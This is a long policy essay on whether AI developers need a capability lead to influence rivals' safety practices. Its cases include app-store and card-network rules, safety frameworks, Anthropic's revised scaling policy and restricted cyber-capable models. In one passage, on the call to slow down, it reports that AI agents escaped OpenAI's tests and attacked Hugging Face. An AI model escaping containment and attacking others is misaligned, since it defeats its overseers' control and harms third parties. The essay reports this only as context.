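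Small shops bore most of this loss. They got about 60% of their traffic from this kind of Meta advertising, while large shops got 30%, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Barred From Stalking Us Across the Internet, Returns for Some Advertisers Plummet*. Google, another very large data collector, seems to have picked up most of the business that Meta lost under the rule.

App makers coped with Apple's App Tracking Transparency rules better than advertising companies had predicted. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2023) compared Apple's App Store with Google's. Fewer new apps appeared on Apple's store at first, but the number soon recovered, and users' reviews showed no meaningful change in quality or engagement.

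The public also benefited measurably. Bian and colleagues compared American zip codes with many iPhone users to those with few, before and after April 2021. Where the share of iPhone users was 10 percentage points higher, complaints to the US consumer finance regulator fell by an extra 6.1%. They estimate that ATT reduced losses from fraud by roughly $274 million a year. This is much less than Meta's forecast loss, but the two sums are not directly comparable, because much of Meta's lost revenue went to other sellers of advertising and the fraud estimate excludes the value people place on privacy itself.

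#### Did Apple favor itself?

Apple also sells advertising, and it never showed the ATT prompt for its own ads. It could say that it did not combine data from different companies, but its own products gave it a large supply of data that small app makers lacked. ZAW (2026), which represents German advertisers, says Apple unilaterally set rules that hindered others and favored its own ads.

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Apple €150 million in March 2025. Its *Targeted advertising* says that protecting privacy was a legitimate aim, but that Apple's method was neither necessary nor proportionate. Consent given through Apple's tracking prompt did not satisfy French law, so app makers had to ask again in a second window. As a result, users had to accept tracking twice, though they could refuse it once. Apple did not ask for consent in its own apps until iOS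 15, and then asked only once. Italy fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025 over the same double request.

Germany's authority concentrated on the wording. Apple's prompt for other companies used a warning hand and the word "tracking", while the prompt for its own ads spoke of "personalized advertising". In the authority's preliminary view, one steered people toward refusing and the other toward agreeing. It closed the case in August 2026 without a fine or a finding that Apple broke the law, after Apple agreed to:

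- remove the hand and the word "tracking"
- give app makers up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, instead of one or two sentences
- let them combine the two requests for consent
- accept an independent monitor for seven years.

PPC Land notes that these commitments bind Apple only in Germany, but Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* reports that the changes will apply in almost all EU countries. Apple said the old prompt was clear and that German privacy regulators agreed. In October, Poland's authority ordered similar changes, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *UOKiK intervenes in Apple’s App Tracking Transparency policy* (2026).

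The regulators left the basic rule in place and objected to the parts that treated Apple better than everyone else. They took more than five years to get those parts changed.

Apple could enforce ATT without having the best advertising business or the best apps because app makers needed iPhone users. Germany's authority found that up to 60% of app makers' turnover depended on Apple's distribution. Apple also had little to lose, since most iPhone owners preferred not to be tracked and Apple usually gets no share of app makers' advertising revenue. It often takes a commission when users pay for apps, so it stood to gain if app makers began charging. Few began charging for downloads, though. A study by Reinhold Kesler, cited by PPC Land, found that ATT raised the chance of an app having an upfront price by only 0.07 percentage points. Nobody has reliably measured how much Apple's own advertising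 gained.

### Card networks and data security

Shops that accept Visa or Mastercard must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Its 12 main requirements include encrypting card numbers sent over public networks, recording who has access to them and testing security regularly. The PCI Security Standards Council, an industry body, writes the standard but says it leaves enforcement to others. The card networks enforce it by contract, through the banks that process shops' card payments.

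In December 2006, Visa gave the largest US merchants until September 30, 2007 to comply with the PCI data security standard. At the time, 36% complied. Compliance reached 65% in late October 2007 and 77% by the end of the year, according to *PCI Compliance Among Retailers Growing* (Schuman, 2008). SC Media reported that Visa fined banks $25,000 a month for each large merchant that did not comply and $5,000 for each mid-sized one.

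Visa also tied lower transaction fees to compliance, which probably mattered more than the fines. If a retailer with $1 billion in Visa sales didn't comply, its bank would face $300,000 a year in fines, but a fee increase of 0.1 percentage points would cost $1 million.

Excluding the merchants would have been too expensive for Visa. The 326 largest made up half of its volume, according to Digital Transactions. If those still out of compliance in October were of average size, Visa would have lost about 17% of its volume by cutting them off. Visa also softened the fee penalty as the deadline approached and many merchants looked certain to miss it. They would lose only the best discounted rate, not all discounts, according to eWeek's *Visa Relaxes Retail Credit Card Security Threats*. Merchants too small to bargain with Visa individually were partly protected because so many of them were late.

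A company that passes its annual assessment may not keep its protections in place for the rest of the year. At interim checks reported by Verizon, which assesses companies' card security, full compliance fell from a peak of 55.4% in 2016 to 27.9% by 2019, according to Security Management's *Payment Problems*. The 2007 figures count merchants that had formally validated their compliance, so they can't be compared with the interim results to show a decline since then.

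By 2023, the share of organizations that fully met each requirement at the interim check ranged from 47.6% to 90.5% across the 12 requirements, according to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report*, so at most 47.6% could have met all of them. Most failures were partial, since organizations lacked only 2% to 9% of the specific protections under each requirement. Compliance was lowest for regular security testing, perhaps because it takes repeated work instead of a single purchase.

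The evidence that the standard prevents theft is weaker. eWeek quotes a Verizon finding that only 8.4% of breached organizations were meeting the requirement to monitor access to card data at the time. Monitoring may well stop some attacks, but the figure could also be low because companies that neglect monitoring are likely to neglect other precautions, and because investigators look harder for failures after a breach.

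Merchants paid for most of the security work. If it prevented theft, cardholders benefited, and so did the card networks, which depend on people trusting cards. Visa could demand the work without having the best payment product because a shop that refused Visa would turn away customers who wanted to use it. Visa also uses the rule to promote technology it favors. Its *Account information security program and PCI* waives the requirement to verify compliance for eligible merchants that process at least 75% of transactions through chip terminals or certain other secure systems.

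### Who has this kind of control in AI?

Anthropic can close the account of a customer that breaks its rules, but it has no such control over OpenAI, which doesn't need Claude to build or sell its own models. A developer that trains its models on Claude's answers does need access to Claude. Anthropic can try to cut it off, but such customers are hard to catch, and they want the answers only while Claude is better than what they already have, so this form of control depends on a capability lead.

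The companies that could withhold something from a rival AI developer mostly own phones, messaging services or data centers:

| Company | What AI developers need from it | What it could check | What refusing them would cost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | iPhone users | What an app displays and which data it requests | Little for an obscure app, a great deal for ChatGPT |
| Google | Android users, cloud computers and AI chips | App behavior and computer use | Cloud sales and, for Anthropic, the value of its investment |
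| Amazon and Microsoft | Cloud computers and business customers | Computer use and data center security | Very large contracts and the value of their investments |
| Meta | WhatsApp users | Whether a business is offering a rival chatbot | Little revenue, but possible action by regulators |

App stores and cloud providers don't control AI developers as tightly as Apple controls the advertising code. If Apple removed ChatGPT from the App Store, iPhone owners could still open it in a browser, and businesses could still connect their software to OpenAI's models. A large AI developer that lost one cloud provider would have more trouble, especially during a shortage of computing capacity, but it could look for another provider.

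The most important safety rules would also be hard to check. Apple can see whether an app asks for permission, but not whether the developer tested its model for dangerous biological knowledge or stopped training when the results were bad. A platform would have to rely on outside assessors, as card networks do. Verizon's interim checks show the weakness of that arrangement. A developer could pass an annual assessment and then relax its precautions while training the next model.

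Google has the strongest position of the frontier developers because it owns things its rivals need. It could require AI apps on Android to come from companies with a published safety framework, even if Gemini were no better than Claude or GPT. But Google competes with those companies, so it could write the rule in its own favor, as regulators believed Apple had done. Apple has less of a conflict of interest over AI because it relies partly on other companies' models.

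Anthropic and OpenAI would have to persuade one of these platform owners to adopt a safety rule. Apple might agree to make AI apps disclose where they send people's data, which its users would probably want. It would have much less reason to ban an app whose developer was training a model too powerful to be safe, since iPhone owners would lose a useful product.

Developers could also act together, within the limits of competition law, as the browser makers did against Symantec. If every major developer refused to serve companies that lacked certain protections against misuse, those companies could not simply switch to another major developer. That could make customers comply, but they could still turn to a developer outside the group or use open-weight models.

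Building a new access point is slow and expensive. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, recognized almost a decade before ATT that Apple and Google could hurt his company through their phones. The company, then called Facebook, launched a phone in 2013, which failed, and bought the virtual reality company Oculus for $3 billion in 2014. By 2021, Carpenter reports, the division built around this effort was spending $12.5 billion a year and earning $2.1 billion, and Meta still had no way to avoid Apple's rule.

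ChatGPT's large audience is starting to give OpenAI control over other companies' access to customers. Shops, travel agencies and software companies may come to need ChatGPT users as app makers need iPhone users, and OpenAI could then require those companies to meet security or privacy terms. It could keep that power after rivals' models caught up, if people kept using ChatGPT out of habit. Anthropic has a smaller degree of this control through Claude's directory of connectors. Either developer's terms would apply to companies that want to sell through its assistant, but not to developers of competing models.

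## When AI developers copied each other's safety practices, did the originator have the best model?

AI developers have copied safety practices from rivals that could not force them to. If developers copy a rival because it is ahead, the company that started each practice should usually have had the best model at the time. The company that started the most widely copied practice, the safety framework, did not have the best model when it did so.

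### The first safety framework

On September 19, 2023, Anthropic (2023) announced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which set safety levels based loosely on US rules for handling dangerous germs. A model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse would be level 3. Anthropic promised not to release such a model if expert testers could still get dangerous help from it. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, it would have to stop training more powerful ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this promise to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

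OpenAI had the best public model at the time. Its GPT-4 ranked first on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, from its launch in 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in late March 2024 (TechSpot's *GPT-4 loses its position as "best" LLM to Claude-3 in LMSYS benchmark* (2024)). After GPT-4 Turbo's release, CIO Dive reported that OpenAI's models held the top three places and Anthropic's the next two. Anthropic also had far fewer customers than OpenAI, so it had neither a capability lead nor a strong market position.

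OpenAI published its own framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), 90 days after Anthropic's. OpenAI planned to rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act independently. It would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or below, and keep developing it only if that risk was high or below.

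Google DeepMind published its framework eight months after Anthropic's. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described a similar plan to define dangerous abilities, test for them regularly and add safeguards when a model came close to having them. By then Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had overtaken GPT-4, so OpenAI's framework is the only clear case of the leader adopting a practice from a company behind it.

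### Who persuaded whom?

The idea came from METR, not Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, developed it while it was part of the Alignment Research Center and called ARC Evals. Anthropic credited the group with originating the approach, and Amodei (2023) told government officials the same in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's announcement, says a good policy should state which abilities a developer's current protections can't handle, how the developer will test for them, when it will pause and how outsiders can check that it keeps its word. METR, then called ARC Evals, was already consulting several parties and thought it realistic that more than one developer would adopt such a policy within months. In its later framework, OpenAI acknowledged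 other organizations for publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies" and linked to ARC Evals' page rather than Anthropic's.

The British government was pressing developers at the same time. In September 2023, its technology secretary asked them for their safety policies ahead of a summit at Bletchley Park. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all responded by October 27, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government also recommended "responsible capability scaling", under which a developer decides in advance which dangerous abilities would make it slow down or pause.

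In its update for the summit, OpenAI announced the Preparedness team, which later ran its framework. Google DeepMind used the British government's term for its approach and published it four days before the next summit, in Seoul.

Most likely, METR supplied the idea, governments set the deadlines and Anthropic provided a working example. Amodei told the summit that he had spent 10% to 20% of his time on Anthropic's policy for three months, and that a co-founder had spent half of theirs. The policy showed rivals that a company selling advanced models could accept such rules, and it gave them a text to adapt. But OpenAI might have written its framework anyway, and outsiders don't know when it started work on it.

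### Sixteen promises and twelve documents

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February, as recorded in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies beforehand, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By December 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks. Most did so after promising the two governments they would, which suggests that the Seoul summit did more than Anthropic's example to spread frameworks beyond the leading developers.

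Four more companies had joined the original 16 by then, so at least eight of the 20 had no framework. Samsung signed in Seoul, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), and so did the French developer Mistral, but neither was among the 12. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, concluded soon after the deadline that most of the original signatories had not fully kept the promise (Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025)).

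The frameworks also differ in how much they could cost a company. The counts below come from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025):

| What the framework contains | Companies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| A plan for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Conditions for holding back a release | 9 |
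| Conditions for stopping development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Every company promised some oversight and future updates, but these promises commit it to little. A third of the companies, including Amazon and xAI, did not say when they would stop developing a model, so the promise that Anthropic considered most notable was among the parts that spread least.

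Even a detailed promise may not change what a company does. Four major developers agreed at the Bletchley summit to let the government test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had not given that access by late April 2024.

There is some evidence that developers have changed their conduct. In May 2025, Anthropic put its level 3 safeguards into effect, including filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reports that some other companies now use similar filters, though it doesn't name them or show that they copied Anthropic's. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that a developer will act on its safety standards, although the model's faults would have troubled customers too.

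### From voluntary frameworks to state laws

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so a developer can break the law by ignoring its own published rules.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days. An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

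Anthropic argues that voluntary policies, including its own, informed these laws. Williams and Freund agree in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, that company frameworks provided a foundation for the laws. But METR had intended such policies as practice for regulation from the start. Its 2023 explanation of them also cites a California state senator who was already discussing responsible scaling, so at least one legislator was interested in the idea before most developers had adopted it.

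In his reply to Nathan Calvin, reprinted by Mowshowitz, Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Lansing counts Anthropic as an opponent of SB 1047, the earlier California bill, but the company's position changed. It criticized the original version in July 2024, then wrote to the governor in August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill the next month despite Anthropic's cautious support. SB 53 might have passed without the company's help.

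A capability lead explains little here, since no developer kept one for long after the spring of 2024. Anthropic's support for SB 53 was probably useful because it let lawmakers point to a large developer that would have to obey the law and was willing to. A small company with an excellent model could not have offered the same reassurance.

Anthropic has since separated its legal duties from its voluntary policy, and it meets the state requirements partly through another document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Calvin criticizes that framework as weaker than the RSP because it contains nothing binding about models used only inside the company. Amodei defends the separation as necessary flexibility. Other developers could copy this arrangement and keep their most ambitious promises in a document that the law may not require them to follow.

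### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a version that no longer promised to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) had described a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protection, but Williams and Freund found an exception in a footnote. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

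Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. It could no longer tell clearly from its tests whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. And no single company could provide some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need, such as security strong enough to stop the most capable foreign intelligence agencies.

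The reasoning behind this was about competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer).

METR anticipated this problem in 2023. It suggested that a developer might continue despite the danger if its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities plainly that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's new policy partly follows this advice by requiring public risk reports every three to six months. The reports must discuss any gap between Anthropic's safeguards and those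 it recommends for the whole industry.

#### When Anthropic would still pause

The new policy keeps a conditional promise for "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams. What Anthropic must do depends on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
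| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A rival is close and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other two and is probably the most likely situation. Rivals have often matched new models within months, and a company rarely has strong evidence about a competitor's unreleased work. This became urgent in November, when Anthropic said it might soon reach its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research.

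Under these conditions, Anthropic will accept a delay unilaterally only while it has a capability lead, regardless of its sales.

#### Did market strength protect the promise?

Anthropic was commercially strong when it made the change. At the start of the year, OpenRouter users were spending far more on its models than on OpenAI's. In the same week as the change, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms at some risk to its business. It could therefore have kept this position even if doing so hurt its business, but it chose not to.

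The company's success may even have made it harder to pause. According to its prospectus, most of its revenue came from models no more than six months old. After a six-month pause, it would have had only older models to sell, while rivals kept improving theirs. A company that keeps its customers by releasing better models has more to lose from a pause as it grows.

After the change, Anthropic kept its existing level 3 protections, which it had been able to introduce at a reasonable cost, and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did. Commercial strength may therefore help a company sustain affordable precautions, even if it doesn't make the company willing to fall behind.

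Critics treated the decision as a breach of trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments. Williams and Freund were more sympathetic. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and that the old rules gave it a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Seven months later, Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that OpenAI had not simply abandoned safety limits on releases.

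### The call to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on developers to improve AI more slowly. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, summarizes the essay's three steps: developers would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek similar limits from China.

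Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all agreed within hours. Anthropic was then one of the largest sellers of AI to businesses, but it shared the frontier with OpenAI and had no clear capability lead.

Altman, Hassabis and Musk had other reasons to support a slowdown, so their support within hours of Amodei's essay probably didn't come from the essay alone. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. A few days before the essay, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning that colleagues believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. AI agents had also escaped from OpenAI's tests and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

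They may also have had a commercial interest in it. Trent argues that audits and limits on the pace of research suit the few companies that can already afford them, and compares an agreement between competitors to a cartel. Subscribers have sued over the call on similar grounds. If every leading company would benefit from a slower race, their agreement is weak evidence that Anthropic influenced them.

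It is even less clear that anyone has slowed down. The White House accord signed later that month is voluntary, and Anthropic kept increasing its own commitments to buy computing that fall. Anthropic could still use those computers cautiously, but a company planning for much slower growth probably would not sign such contracts.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Bringing in outside evaluators was the one step a developer could take alone, and Anthropic promised to do so without waiting for its rivals. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

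About a month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

OpenAI thus admitted more organizations, while Anthropic gave one of them broader access. The differences matter because a limited scope might keep an evaluator from seeing the most worrying work, and a delay could hold back a warning until after a model's release.

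This is the best recent example of a rival adopting something close to Anthropic's practice. Outsiders now work inside both companies, which goes further than publishing a document. Anthropic's public promise in September probably pressured OpenAI to respond. But METR was working with both companies, and agreements about confidential information take time to negotiate, so OpenAI may have begun its talks before Anthropic announced anything. It is too early to know whether either company will change a decision because an evaluator objects.

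### A bill that divided Anthropic's allies

Anthropic had less success with a draft federal bill that it circulated in Congress and that Politico published on October 16. The bill would have let the government block a model's release if the model posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Officials would have had to prove the danger in court, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill also would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and it would have overridden some state laws.

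Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Amodei later acknowledged that the company could have handled the matter better.

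Anthropic had a large business, one of the best models and good access to lawmakers, yet it couldn't persuade many of the people who usually want stricter AI rules. They objected to the bill's contents, so having a better model would not have changed their minds. Having previously supported a law like SB 53 was also of limited help, because critics compared the new proposal with the state protections it would have replaced.

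### Practices that nobody copied

Other developers have not always copied the company with the best model. In 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model and ChatGPT had by far the largest audience, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by that June to research on controlling AI smarter than people. No other major developer seems to have made a comparable pledge. Matching it would have been expensive, and no government was asking developers to do so.

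Rivals have also rarely copied the acts of restraint that required the biggest sacrifices from Anthropic. Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. This was a weak test of whether rivals would follow, because they could hardly have imitated a delay they didn't know about. The Pentagon dispute was a stronger test because Anthropic's refusal was public, and OpenAI still took over the contract. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI also stopped supporting controls on exports to China, while Anthropic continued to support them.

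Openness about risks can also put a company at a disadvantage. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, which Lansing quotes, that regulators have used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny than "less transparent competitors" receive. In March 2026, Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier developer gave structured explanations of its decisions to proceed like those in Anthropic's risk reports. Competitors have little reason to invite closer scrutiny unless a law applies it to everyone.

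### What the cases can show about cause

The cases differ in who started the practice, what it would cost to copy and who else was pushing for it:

| Practice and originator | Originator's model | Originator's market position | Who followed | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, Anthropic, September 2023 | Behind OpenAI's | Weak | OpenAI in three months, Google DeepMind in eight, nine others by December 2025 | METR, two governments |
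| 20% of computing for safety, OpenAI, 2023 | The best | Strongest | No major developer known | None needed |
| Call for a slower pace, Anthropic, September 2026 | Close to the best | Strong | Heads of three rivals within hours, in words | Employees' letter, public alarm, self-interest |
| Embedded evaluators, Anthropic, October 2026 | Close to the best | Strong | OpenAI in about a month | METR, public pressure |

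OpenAI was the leading developer when it adopted a safety framework, a practice that a company with a less capable model had used first. It also had the best model when it made its computing pledge, but no other developer matched the pledge. These cases make it hard to argue that a capability lead determines which practices spread.

These cases don't show that market position can replace a capability lead. Anthropic was commercially weak when it published the most widely copied practice. By 2026 it was commercially strong, but it was also at or near the frontier, so either its market position or its models could explain the attention it received. A useful test would need a developer with many loyal customers and a clearly inferior model, and none of these cases has one. They also don't include a developer far behind the frontier whose safety practice the leaders then adopted. Anthropic's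 models ranked just below OpenAI's in 2023, and rivals might have ignored the same policy from a company they didn't regard as a competitor.

There are also few cases, and Anthropic originated the practice in most of them. Practices that spread are easier to find than those that rivals ignored, which makes the originators look more influential than they were. Internal records could help clarify Anthropic's influence on OpenAI's framework. That influence would look much smaller if OpenAI had begun drafting the framework before September 19, 2023, and larger if its staff had cited Anthropic's policy to overcome resistance from executives.

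It is clearer which practices spread than why they did. Rivals quickly published frameworks and endorsed a slower pace, both of which left them free to decide what to do next. They were much slower to promise to stop development, and they didn't match OpenAI's computing pledge or join Anthropic in refusing the Pentagon. Outside evaluators fall somewhere in between, because they cost little but can embarrass the company that lets them in.

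## What kinds of influence need a capability lead?

Rivals copied Anthropic's safety framework while OpenAI had the better model. Any company can publish a framework at any time, but only the first developer to reach a dangerous capability can make certain decisions.

Customers, sales channels and developer tools give a company power over models that are on sale. But the worst accidents might involve models that developers are still training or use only inside the company, and Anthropic can't use its customers' loyalty to delay OpenAI's next training run. This problem may be growing. Parekh relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their companies' strongest models can be safely released. The companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and even whether to train them at all. If the best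 models never go on sale, a large market share will give a developer little control over them.

The best argument that market position is not enough is that a developer needs a capability lead to decide how a dangerous ability is first released, to have spare months for safety work, to study the most capable models, and to use AI to build better AI faster than its rivals. The evidence for these claims varies a lot.

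### Deciding first how a dangerous ability is released

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too skilled at cyberattacks for general sale. It gave the model to a few major technology companies through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had an equally good model. Anthropic offered the companies up to $100 million in free use. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the policy institute IAPS, calls the project a "differential access program".

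Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests to measure Mythos Preview's lead. Most of them test how well a model writes exploits, which turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Counting from April, a developer that stayed three months ahead of the trend would match Mythos Preview after about four months, in August, and one exactly on the trend would match it in November.

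*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, also found a step up from earlier models. In one of the simulated network attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten.

The model's advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws discovered was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for much extra searching, and Epoch AI thinks earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The restriction probably hindered attackers mainly by denying them the model's skill at writing exploits.

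Anthropic could do that only because nobody else was selling an equally good model. If OpenAI had started selling one the next day, attackers could have used it instead, and Anthropic would have given up sales for very little benefit.

The restriction was also short. On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards. Other developers' models caught up in general ability over the following months. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was close to the frontier on broad tests in July, and Google opened its latest frontier model to everyone on October 13 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Strong general scores don't prove that these models write exploits as well as Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI's trend suggests that Anthropic's lead in that skill lasted roughly four to seven months.

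Anthropic's choice may have had a longer-lasting effect on how other companies handle such models. OpenAI runs its own program for finding software flaws, called Daybreak, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists a "trusted access" program called Fairwind. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos #3* that all the major players seemed to be cooperating on the response. But attackers threaten everyone's software, so the companies had their own reasons to cooperate, and Anthropic's example may not have caused these programs.

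Of the powers in dispute, the power to make the first decision most clearly needs a capability lead. A developer with many customers and an average model never gets to make that decision, and could influence it only through a law or agreement that bound whoever was ahead. Even the leader can lose control of the decision, as Anthropic did in June when the US government's export order led it to switch off Fable 5.

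### Spending spare months on safety

A developer that is ahead can "burn the lead" by pausing improvements to its models, putting its staff and computers to work on safety, and resuming before a rival overtakes it.

CA23 thinks Anthropic's real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it can still control, pause for alignment research, then let AI rapidly improve itself and gamble on one decisive act to make the world safe. CA23 considers the plan deeply flawed but credits it as one of the few anyone has fully laid out. Amodei describes the company's aims differently, writing that the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

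Suppose the safety work takes six months, the developer makes no other progress during that time, and its closest rival keeps improving at the usual pace:

| | One-month lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Work finished when the rival draws level | One-sixth | All of it, with a month to spare |
| Position once the work is finished | Five months behind | One month ahead |
| Delay the rival must accept to keep the developer from falling behind | Five months | None |

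CA23 predicts that Anthropic will have a lead of less than a month when it wants to pause, so its position would be slightly worse than in the first column. Anthropic could resume racing with less than a sixth of the work done, or finish the work and fall five months behind.

A strong market position makes it easier for Anthropic to finish its safety work. Large customers seem to take about a year to move most of their spending, so Anthropic could survive being five months behind. But the rival would reach the dangerous stage first, without having done the safety work. Anthropic would have saved its business without making the public safer, unless the rival adopted Anthropic's safety results in time.

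A developer could also pause to see whether others will follow. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one leading company stop developing new capabilities and resume if its rivals carry on. During the pause, its staff would work on alignment and products. A company with many customers would have plenty of useful product work, and a two-month pause would set it back by about two months at most. However, it would be hard to judge whether rivals had really slowed down, and Irving concedes that companies do not usually act on such ambiguous evidence.

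Pausing might be less damaging than it seems. Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that models have improved so quickly that the leading companies have fallen behind on several business problems, and that slower progress would give them time to catch up.

#### How much time has Anthropic given up?

Amodei writes that the company has often sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first Claude for about six months.

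Anthropic's recent sacrifices are smaller. In October, Mowshowitz read its prospectus as saying that the company would not slow down on its own. On November 30, Amodei announced two unilateral steps. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on better models. It is also delaying pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors apparently did not expect either step to cost much.

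Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that if Anthropic kept the 14-day wait for every model, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later. The pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. These are middle values from wide ranges. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer of 14 days so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude remain before the most dangerous stage, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks.

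The value of a lead also depends on how long the safety work takes. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. If it took three years, a seven-month lead would cover less than a fifth of the work. Developers would then need an international agreement whether their lead was one month or seven, since Chinese companies would catch up long before the work was done.

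### Studying the most capable models

Anthropic's oldest argument for building frontier models is that safety research needs them. *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, an early essay, adds that nobody has a good theory of how these systems work, so experiments on current models are the best way to learn about them.

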